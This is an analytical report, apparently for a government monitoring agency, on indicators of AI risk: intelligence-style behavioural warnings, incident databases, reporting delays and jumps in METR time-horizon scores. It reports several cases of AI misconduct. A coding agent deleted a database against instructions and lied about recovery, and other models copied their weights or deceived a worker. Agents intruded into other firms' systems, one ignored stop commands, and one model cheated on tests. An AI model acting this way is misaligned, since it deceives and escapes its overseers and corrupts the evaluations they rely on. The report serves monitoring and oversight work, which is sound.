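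Scheming may still have necessary precursors. When a model schemes after failing a precursor test, either the skill was unnecessary or the test did not measure it, and Apollo Research can't always tell which. In either case, an agency relying on the precursor test would have missed the warning. Apollo's scheming tests also mixed what models can do with what they are inclined to do, and it presents the study as a research note with less rigour than a full paper. Apollo sensibly recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. A list of indicators should therefore pair each precursor with a direct test, or with a note explaining why none exists.

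### Seven behaviours from intelligence work

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply an intelligence method called Indications and Warning to loss of control. The method developed in the United States after the Second World War, when analysts wanted warning of missile launches, troop deployments and military build-ups. They listed in advance what an adversary would do to prepare for these, and used the list to decide what information to collect. For loss of control, the list consists of AI system behaviours.

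The idea came from a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, with members from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy. The Institute held four closed discussions between April and October 2025, interviewed AI researchers and engineers, and ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants respond to a simulated crisis. The three authors combined this material with published experiments and known incidents, and proposed seven indicators. They then described eleven documented cases and labelled each with the indicators it showed. The last column counts those labels.

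| Indicator | Short definition | Cases with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | 4 |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people through misstatement or omission | 3 |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings | 1 |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
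| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, permissions, human help or other resources beyond authorised limits | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training | 2 |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over the course of deployment | 1 |

The labels add up to 15 because three cases have more than one. In one of these, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label this case as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

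Deception and scheming overlap because a system that appears aligned while pursuing other goals almost inevitably gives people a false belief. Two of the three deception cases are also labelled scheming. In the third, training rewarded models for confident answers, so they learned to mislead without needing a hidden goal.

Manipulation differs in principle from deception and scheming because it can work with true statements, but it will often appear alongside them. In the experiment behind the one manipulation case, language models learned to pick out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users, and behaved properly with everyone else. If such a model also lied to the 2%, it would meet the definition of deception. An analyst who thought it was hiding a goal from its testers would add scheming, and the same chat logs would then be the evidence for all three labels.

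An agency that listed the three separately would collect much the same evidence three times. The overlap alone can also raise the warning level, because the level depends partly on how many of the framework's indicators appear together in one case.

The zero in the table is odd, because the report says that all seven indicators have already appeared. At least two of its cases seem to fit the definition of resource acquisition. In one, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. In another, models copied their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to an outside server. So the labels depend heavily on who applies them. A case that came after the report is less doubtful. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the OpenAI agents behind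 the July 2026 intrusion had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

The description of the method leaves out how the group accepted or rejected candidates and how many it considered, so another team couldn't repeat the exercise to see whether it also arrived at seven indicators. The participants also knew the recent experiments well, and their list closely resembles those experiments. This makes the indicators realistic, but it may bias the list towards behaviour that researchers have already learned to provoke.

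Several of the definitions also require an analyst to know what a system was trying to do. Three US government agencies published a definition in October 2026 that is easier to apply. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident by significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. An analyst can usually look up an agent's instructions, but not its goals. The exception is when an attacker has hidden instructions in the material the agent read, which the agencies also count as instructions. The agency could rewrite the behavioural indicators in the same style, for example as "an agent changes its own permissions without instructions to do so", and leave the argument about scheming for later.

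### How the three methods compare

| Method | Coverage | Lead time | Dependence on the experts' picture of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Any event that experts can map, including social and economic ones | Possibly years, but the graph has no dates | High, because the experts choose both the nodes and the arrows |
| Precursory capabilities | What models can do, but not how people use them | Long for distant skills, short for close ones | Moderate, because tests can show that a skill was not necessary |
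| Indications and Warning | Listed behaviours, whatever path led to them | Short, because a system is already misbehaving | Low for the path, high for what misbehaviour will look like |

Longer lead times require more assumptions. Suppose a canary is four arrows away from the harm and each arrow has an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For a canary one arrow away, the chance is 80%, but there is much less time to respond. These numbers are illustrative, and other paths could connect the canary to the harm, but a team that wants several years' warning will have to accept that many of its canaries won't be followed by the harm.

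Behavioural indicators avoid most of these assumptions, but they give warning late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that AI systems can act faster than people respond, and that the systems may already be in wide use by the time the signs are severe. They also expect "unknown unknowns", ways of losing control that none of the seven behaviours would reveal.

None of the methods is good enough to use alone, and for a small team the order matters. Behaviours and outcomes are probably the best place to start, because they require the fewest guesses about how the harm will come about. A graph can then supply one or two earlier signs for each risk, and precursor tests can help where the danger lies in what a model is able to do. For the two risks discussed here, a first list might look like this:

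| Risk | Earlier sign | Later sign |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone fraud | How closely models can imitate a voice from a short recording | Fraud losses that banks report |
| Loss of control | Results of direct tests for covert action under strong oversight | Cases in which agents changed their own permissions without instructions |

The agency's team can check its forty existing proposals the same way, by writing next to each one the path to harm it lies on. The team can then drop proposals that lie on no path and merge those that would pick up the same event, as proposals for deception and scheming often do. Power centralisation still has no monthly indicator, but a graph might at least show which earlier steps somebody could measure.

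## Incidents as indicators

The later signs on the agency's first list, such as the fraud losses that banks report, come from records of things that have already gone wrong. For AI, the easiest such records to obtain are public collections of incidents, and several of the forty proposals are essentially monthly counts of new entries. Counting entries takes little work, but the count can rise for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI systems are.

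### What an incident count measures

The number of reports in a month is roughly the product of three factors:

reports = uses × harms per use × chance that someone notices and reports a harm

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that people hold 100 million chatbot conversations in January, that two conversations in a million end in harm, and that 6% of the harms reach a database. The database receives 100 × 2 × 0.06 = 12 reports. In June people hold 150 million conversations, and the rate of harm is the same, but newspapers have taken an interest, so 8% of the harms reach the database. It receives 150 × 2 × 0.08 = 24 reports.

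Reports have doubled and harms have risen by half, from 200 to 300, but the harm per conversation has not changed. If developers had cut the harm per conversation by a quarter, the database would still have received 18 reports in June, 50% more than in January. Agencies need the number of harms to plan help for victims and the harm per conversation to judge whether products are getting safer, but they cannot work out either from the number of reports alone.

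Published trends have the same problem. According to TIME, reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, but part of the rise reflects more media coverage. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it is a poor substitute for dividing by AI use, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

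Underreporting is easier to correct for in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. If that estimate is right, dividing the reported count by 0.91 gives a figure close to the true number.

For AI, an agency could roughly estimate the total number of harms by comparing two collections, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one collection lists 60 chatbot harms, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The second collection contains 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all chatbot harms, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. This works only if the two collections are compiled independently. Collections that both rely on the news tend to include the same prominent events, so the true total is probably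 higher than the estimate.

### How the main collections gather events

According to the OECD, the language models that sort news stories for its monitor label each event twice, first from a summary and then from the separate articles. The most common label among the articles becomes the event's final label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

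The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public about harms and near harms. Editors review the reports and combine those about the same event into a single numbered entry.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents the third collection, which takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. An agency that treats a rise in both as confirmation from two independent sources will therefore be too confident.

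| Collection | Source of events | Count on its own page |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News articles | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' searches | Entry numbers up to at least 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| MIT's incident tracker | AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents in mid-November 2026 |

The OECD counts also suggest that its monitor finds about 30 events a day rather than 10. When its latest entry dated from 10 November, the OECD page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. About 22 days later the total was 630 higher, an increase of about 29 a day. This would not support the higher figure if the OECD was also adding older events at the time.

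The OECD total is more than ten times the others partly because it includes hazards. Of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six are hazards, and five of those record a public figure or agency warning about AI, including Elon Musk's warning about human extinction. The hazards from the previous day include an AI-driven attack on two Greek ministries, which their defenders stopped, and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices. An agency that wants to count near misses like the attack has to separate them by hand from opinions like the forecast.

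### Duplicates, spikes and missing causes

The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so long-running stories count more than once. One entry from 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which was already reported in 2025. Lawsuits are especially likely to be counted repeatedly, because each filing, ruling and settlement brings new coverage.

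Media attention to AI incidents also rises and falls. Marko Grobelnik, a digital champion for Slovenia at the European Commission, told Business Standard (2026) that incidents spike before elections. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage is increasing for some, declining for others, and intermittent for others. Each time journalists return to an intermittent theme, it can look like a new emergency.

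Editors' choices can also cause spikes in incident counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search was worth doing because media elsewhere had given many of these cases little or no attention, but it affects the trend. Atherton's roundups cover 101 new entries for August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148. Without the Kosovo entries, the last figure would have been at most 133.

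A change of method can distort a series even more. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025), a paper mainly about how authorities should handle reports, extrapolates the OECD counts to 2030. Monthly events had risen from about 20 in 2018 to over 500 in late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper's scenarios for 2030 range from a decline below current levels to more than 2,500 a month. Its data end in October 2024, the month before the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models. The recent rate of 29 a day comes to about 870 a month, barely above the 2024 peak, and nobody can tell from these figures whether events levelled off or the new method is stricter. The OECD has been reclassifying the older events, which should eventually make the series comparable.

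The collections also contain little about causes. Grobelnik said that current monitoring has no notion of causality. The AI Incident Database tried to fill the gap by attaching official responses from the companies involved, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, describes some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent of harm as unavoidable. One of the 2026 entries concerns a fatal car crash into a Texas home, and its title cites the driver's reported statement as the source for the role of driver assistance. Without knowing the causes, a monitoring team can't tell whether ten similar incidents share one fault, or whether a developer's repair has worked.

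There is also no agreed definition of an incident that would make the counts consistent. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* deliberately leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called for standard definitions at the same event as Grobelnik in February 2026. In October, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, still found no standards for AI incidents. For now, the agency has to write its own rule for what counts as an incident and apply it unchanged for long enough to see a trend.

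### How late the reports arrive

At least three dates matter when monitoring an incident: when it happened, when the responsible company learned of it, and when someone outside the company did. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into or probed other organisations' systems show that these dates can be far apart.

The largest incident was the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage by Fortune. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

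| Case (2026) | Event | Company knew | Disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches non-public Medicare files | 18 June | No date given | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | No date given | 30 July | At least 91 days for any April breach |
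| Agents in a Trajectory Labs test target Epoch AI's website | Late October | No date given | By 15 November | Two to four weeks |

On 15 July, the Medicare access was four weeks old, the Anthropic breaches had begun and the attack on Hugging Face was over, but none of the three was in the public record yet.

The delay has two parts: the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so a law requiring companies to report within, say, three days of learning about an incident would not have made the news public sooner. Such a law might have helped in the other cases, but nobody can tell how much without knowing when the companies noticed. The agency should therefore record, wherever it can, when each incident happened, when the company noticed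 it and when it became public, and ask companies for the second date, which is usually missing.

Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are biased towards short delays because the table can't include incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. Disclosures also come in clusters. Matias and Zhang report that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A count by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in incidents in late July, although some of them had happened months earlier.

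The databases add further delay. Of the first 120 entries in Atherton's May to July batch, only 39 have an incident date in those three months. Another 78 are older, including 47 from before 2026, and three have no date. An article datelined 2 September 2026 about a Taiwanese voice-cloning fraud appeared on the database's front page under the date 14 November, 73 days later.

The remedy is to record incidents by the date they happened and treat recent months as incomplete. Suppose that in the past only 40% of a month's incidents were known by the end of the following month. If the team knows of 20 incidents from last month at the end of this month, its best estimate of last month's total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The estimate will be poor when companies suddenly begin searching their logs, as they did in July, but it is better than concluding from the count of 20 that incidents fell.

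### Designing a better source of reports

Counting news stories is a makeshift way to track incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out the choices involved in designing a dedicated reporting system, drawing on older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible for it |
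| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside organisations, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows | Sharing the information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

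The first choice affects most of the others. Engineers are unlikely to voluntarily report a mistake to an office that can fine their employer, so systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare. The paper suggests that governments with both goals may need separate systems. Matias and Zhang describe a version of the problem in New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most expensive models to set up reporting processes. They argue that the law gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend strong conflict-of-interest standards and infrastructure that makes reports easier to submit.

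Another lesson from the older industries is to collect reports from several kinds of people. The US aviation authority runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians. In its wildlife collision data, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. With AI, the developer may know about the model, the business using it may know about the setting, and the customer may know about the harm. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover this whole chain because developers often can't observe what happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A rule that covers only the largest developers would miss the incidents they can't observe.

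Near misses deserve extra effort to track because they provide information before anyone is hurt, but they are also the easiest events to keep quiet. Journalists rarely hear about a command that an engineer stopped in time. A confidential channel for reporting near misses would probably be more useful to the agency than a fourth source of news stories, though it would take longer to set up.

### Which reports to read first

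As reports increase, the agency runs out of time to review them all, as it already does with indicators. The usual solution is to score each report for severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on ten types of harm. Like the Delphi survey, it uses five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

People do not apply such scales consistently. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. Rating an incident 1 when the other person chose 4 therefore costs nine times as much as a difference of one level. The formula is

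kappa = 1 − observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance

The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair", which means their disagreement penalty was 69% of what chance would have produced. Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree, if nearly all their ratings are the same. This may have lowered the score here, since many of the ten harm types will have been irrelevant to any one incident. The sample was also small, at ten incidents. Even so, the agency shouldn't base an alert on the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4.

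Several language models agreed with the two reviewers' eventual consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other. This standard is low, but meeting it makes automatic scoring reasonable for a first sort. The choice of model also matters. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, the most consistent model gave the same rating 94% of the time and the least consistent 69%.

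Scales of actual harm also undervalue near misses. In one AI Incident Database entry, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop. Losing some emails would be a minor harm, but an agent that ignores a stop command might do much more damage elsewhere. Giving each report two scores, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could plausibly have followed, would keep such cases from ranking last. The second score is more speculative, so it should come with a sentence of explanation.

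Cebrian and colleagues simulated what happens over time when an authority chooses reports by priority. In the simulation, ordinary users submit an average of 25 reports a month, organised public testing produces 12 and experts send five. The authority can handle half of the resulting work. Each report has a randomly drawn cost, potential damage *d*, and accessibility *a*, a number from 0 to 1 for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority is

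p = ln(1 + a × d)

A user's report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 scores ln(71) ≈ 4.3. An expert's report with accessibility 0.3 and damage 1,000 scores ln(301) ≈ 5.7. The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating. The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months and used the first three months to set the authority's capacity.

| Policy | How the authority chooses | Mean potential damage of handled reports | Mean cost |
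|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | By order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random | By lot | 205 | 8.2 |
| Priority-based | By highest priority | 559 | 11.2 |
| Diversity-prioritised | By priority, adjusted to cover more types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

Choosing by priority roughly triples the average potential damage of the reports the authority handles. This result is partly built in, because the simulation assumes that experts report more damaging problems and the policy selects for damage. The paper also defines the policy in two ways that can conflict. In the written description, the authority takes the most serious reports first, but in the formula it chooses the set of reports within its budget that has the greatest total priority. A typical report in the simulation costs about 4.5 if it comes from a user and 20 if it comes from an expert. At those costs the formula would favour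 users, since four reports like the one above have a total priority of about 17 and cost less than one expert report with a priority of 5.7. The higher average cost under the priority policy suggests that the simulation followed the written description.

In a second version of the model, a group's incentive to report rises when the authority handles more than an expected share of its reports and falls when it handles less. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected share is 50%, that the authority handles 30% of users' reports and 80% of experts', and that incentives adjust at a rate of 0.2 a month. Users' incentive is then multiplied each month by 1 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.96, and experts' by 1.06. Experts' incentive reaches the model's upper limit of 1.5 times its starting level after seven months, and users' incentive falls to the lower limit of half its starting level after 17 months.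 In the published run, experts' incentives rose while those of users and public testers declined. Security problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back.

The decline in interest follows from an assumed rule rather than from observations of real people. The rule is plausible, but the speed of the decline is a guess. The researchers also applied their policies to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and the priority policy again dealt with high-scoring cases first. This test shows that the sorting works on real text, but not whether neglected reporters give up.

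The agency can guard against the effect with little effort by acknowledging every report and reserving, say, a fifth of its reading time for a random sample of those with low scores. The sample would also show how often the scoring misses something serious, which neither the priority policy nor the diversity adjustment can reveal.

### How high incidents should rank

The best reason to rank incidents high is that they have actually happened, so they don't depend on whether experts drew a causal graph correctly. They can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to map. In 2026, for instance, scammers in Florida reportedly sent families AI-generated images of their missing dogs and asked for money to pay the vet. An expert panel would probably not list that as a milestone. Incidents also persuade people in a way that test scores seldom do. Companies could have searched their records for escaped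 agents at any time, but according to Matias and Zhang, they made the discoveries after OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm.

However, incident reports come late, miss an unknown share of harms, and are least informative about the gravest risks. Suppose a type of disaster has never occurred in five years of monitoring. If its rate is constant at λ a year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−5λ), which falls to 5% only when λ is about 0.6. Five years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a rate of more than one every two years, even if every disaster would have been reported and the technology had not changed. Such a record is even weaker evidence for AI systems that change every few months.

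How much these weaknesses matter depends on the harm. Fraud is frequent, each case does limited damage, and a count that arrives three months late can still guide a response. Monitoring for loss of control should not wait for harm to occur, so the useful events to track are near misses and contained intrusions. Until recently, these were rare enough that analysts could read every report in full.

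A total count from any of the databases should therefore rank low, because it mixes changes in use, harm and attention that nobody can separate. A narrow count can rank much higher, and the agency could give one of its five places to cases in which an agent took significant actions outside its operator's limits. This count would include cases that someone stopped in time, and would record each case by the date of the event. The agency could also read the general databases once a quarter, which takes a few hours, to look for harms that its list of candidates has left out.

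## Capability jumps as indicators

Incident reports describe harm and near misses afterward. Tests of new models' capabilities come earlier, sometimes before release. Several of the agency's forty proposals are for an alert whenever AI makes a "jump". The word could mean any of three events, which call for different responses.

| Event | Invented example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A step above the trend | Scores on a hacking test have risen two points a month for a year, and a new model scores 20 points more than the last one | Check the measurement and look for a cause |
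| A lasting change of slope | Scores begin to rise four points a month and keep doing so | Test more often and bring plans forward |
| The crossing of a danger threshold | A model reaches 50%, the level at which the team promised to commission an outside review | Commission the review |

If scores rise steadily, a model exactly on the trend will eventually cross the danger threshold, so a team that looks only for unexpected jumps could miss the event it most wanted to catch. A large jump can also be harmless if models remain far below any dangerous level.

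### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a convenient series in which to look for jumps, because it puts models from several years on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody has a usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.
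2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer: p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls.
4. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes for a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes for an 80% success rate.

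A model's time horizon is the amount of continuous human work it can replace with a 50% success rate, according to a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026). People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone, but models that succeed are usually much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people in the comparison know little about the project when they start, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours.

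### Days ahead of the trend

A gain of 100 minutes would be enormous for a model with an expected score of 50 minutes and trivial for one with an expected score of 5,000. To compare the two, an analyst can calculate how many days early a model reached its score:

expected score = earlier score × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

days ahead = doubling time × log₂(observed score ÷ expected score)

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The calculation for two Anthropic models, starting from OpenAI's GPT-5, looks like this:

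| Starting point | New model | Expected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025, 214 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 214 × 2^(109/131) ≈ 381 minutes | 320 minutes | 33 days behind |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025, 320 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 320 × 2^(73/131) ≈ 471 minutes | 719 minutes | 80 days ahead |

Eighty days in a single release looks like a jump, but the result changes a great deal with reasonable changes to the calculation.

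| Change to the calculation | Position of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 days ahead |
| Start from GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.5 | 47 days ahead |
| Use 107 or 161 days, the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time | 52 or 115 days ahead |
| Use 89 days, METR's doubling time since 2024 | 31 days ahead |
| Reduce the score of Opus 4.5 by 20% | 122 days ahead |
| Leave out the public tasks for Opus 4.6 | 17 days behind |

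The lead is smaller when measured from GPT-5 than from Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.5 scored below the trend and a weak starting point makes the next model look strong. Comparing each model with a line fitted through all the leading models is safer than comparing it with its immediate predecessor.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 include the correction, but the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 do not, so the comparison probably understates the jump. A monitor should take all three scores from one edition of METR's data before reporting a result. The doubling time matters less. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, gives 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results for 26 models, and using that figure would change the answer by only about two days.

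The last row is the most serious. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about 15% are public. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons usually change by 5% to 10%. Most of the difference comes from four research engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at these tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the improvement may be real but limited to one type of work.

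The confidence intervals are also wide. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the upper end is above the estimate for Opus 4.6. These intervals mainly reflect the choice of tasks. All three models attempted largely the same tasks, so comparisons between the models are probably more reliable than the intervals suggest.

A careful monitor would conclude that Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of the trend on some tasks, but that a general jump is unproven. The log entry might read "ahead of trend, unconfirmed", with a note to check other tests and the next two or three leading models. Waiting for those results is reasonable because 12 hours of software work is not in itself a danger threshold. If it were, the promised review should start at once with a check of the measurement.

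### One step or a faster trend

After a single step, later models stay the same number of days ahead of the old trend, but after an increase in slope, the lead keeps growing. If the doubling time falls from 131 to 89 days, every calendar day brings 131 ÷ 89 ≈ 1.47 days of progress at the old rate. The lead then grows by 0.47 days a day, reaching 80 days after nearly six months and 172 after a year. A single model that is 80 days ahead could therefore reflect either a step that has just happened or a faster trend that began nearly six months earlier, and only results from later models can show which.

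METR's data appear to show a faster trend. The doubling time is about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, says growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year since. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold annual growth corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, while a doubling time of 89 days would mean 17-fold growth, so people who agree that progress sped up can still disagree about how much.

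Some of the acceleration may come from changes to the test. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. When the same models were scored on the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier scores and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper.

Errors in the task lengths could have a similar effect. People's times for the same task vary widely, and METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Many of the longest tasks are likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the scores of only the strongest models. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, with a great deal of uncertainty, but would hardly affect models before Opus 4.5.

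An analyst who chooses the starting date after seeing the data can find a change of slope in almost any noisy series. A fairer test is to write down the trends with and without the change today, record the predictions from each for the next few models, and see which come closer to the actual results.

### Reaching a threshold on schedule

The same arithmetic gives a rough date for a threshold crossing:

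days until crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current score)

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Suppose the agency interprets this as a 50% horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes in February 2026. If the horizon of new models doubles every 131 days from there, it will reach 80 hours 359 days later, in late January 2027. With a doubling time of 89 days, it will do so in early October 2026. The two estimates give dates almost four months apart, and the agency should prepare for the earlier one.

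The test also needs tasks long enough to measure performance at the threshold. METR's January set contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. At 131 days per doubling, a model exactly on trend would have passed 16 hours around 1 April 2026. After that, the January set could not distinguish a model on trend from one far above it. METR released an updated version with much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

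Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that the tests' designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means once it is reached. Sarma and colleagues still recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, which is consistent with their warning if crossing a threshold obliges someone to hold a review and leaves the policy decision to that review. A small agency can also promise a review more easily than an automatic policy change.

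### When the test changes instead of the model

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. In July, the foundation had reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. A monitor that compared that score with 99.9% would record a gain of about 70 points, more than twice the like-for-like gain of about 33. The higher score is still useful because it shows what a developer can get from the model with suitable tools.

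Software changes also affect METR's series. When METR reran its earlier tasks on new infrastructure, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that increase equals 56 days of apparent progress, though the model had not changed. Much of the difference was probably due to chance, since METR found significant differences only for two other models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did worse on the new system.

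Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's score can fall when the model does better. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks that it should have found easy. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the fitted curve dropped more steeply among the long tasks and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

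Cheating produced a much larger discrepancy. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tried on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
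|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

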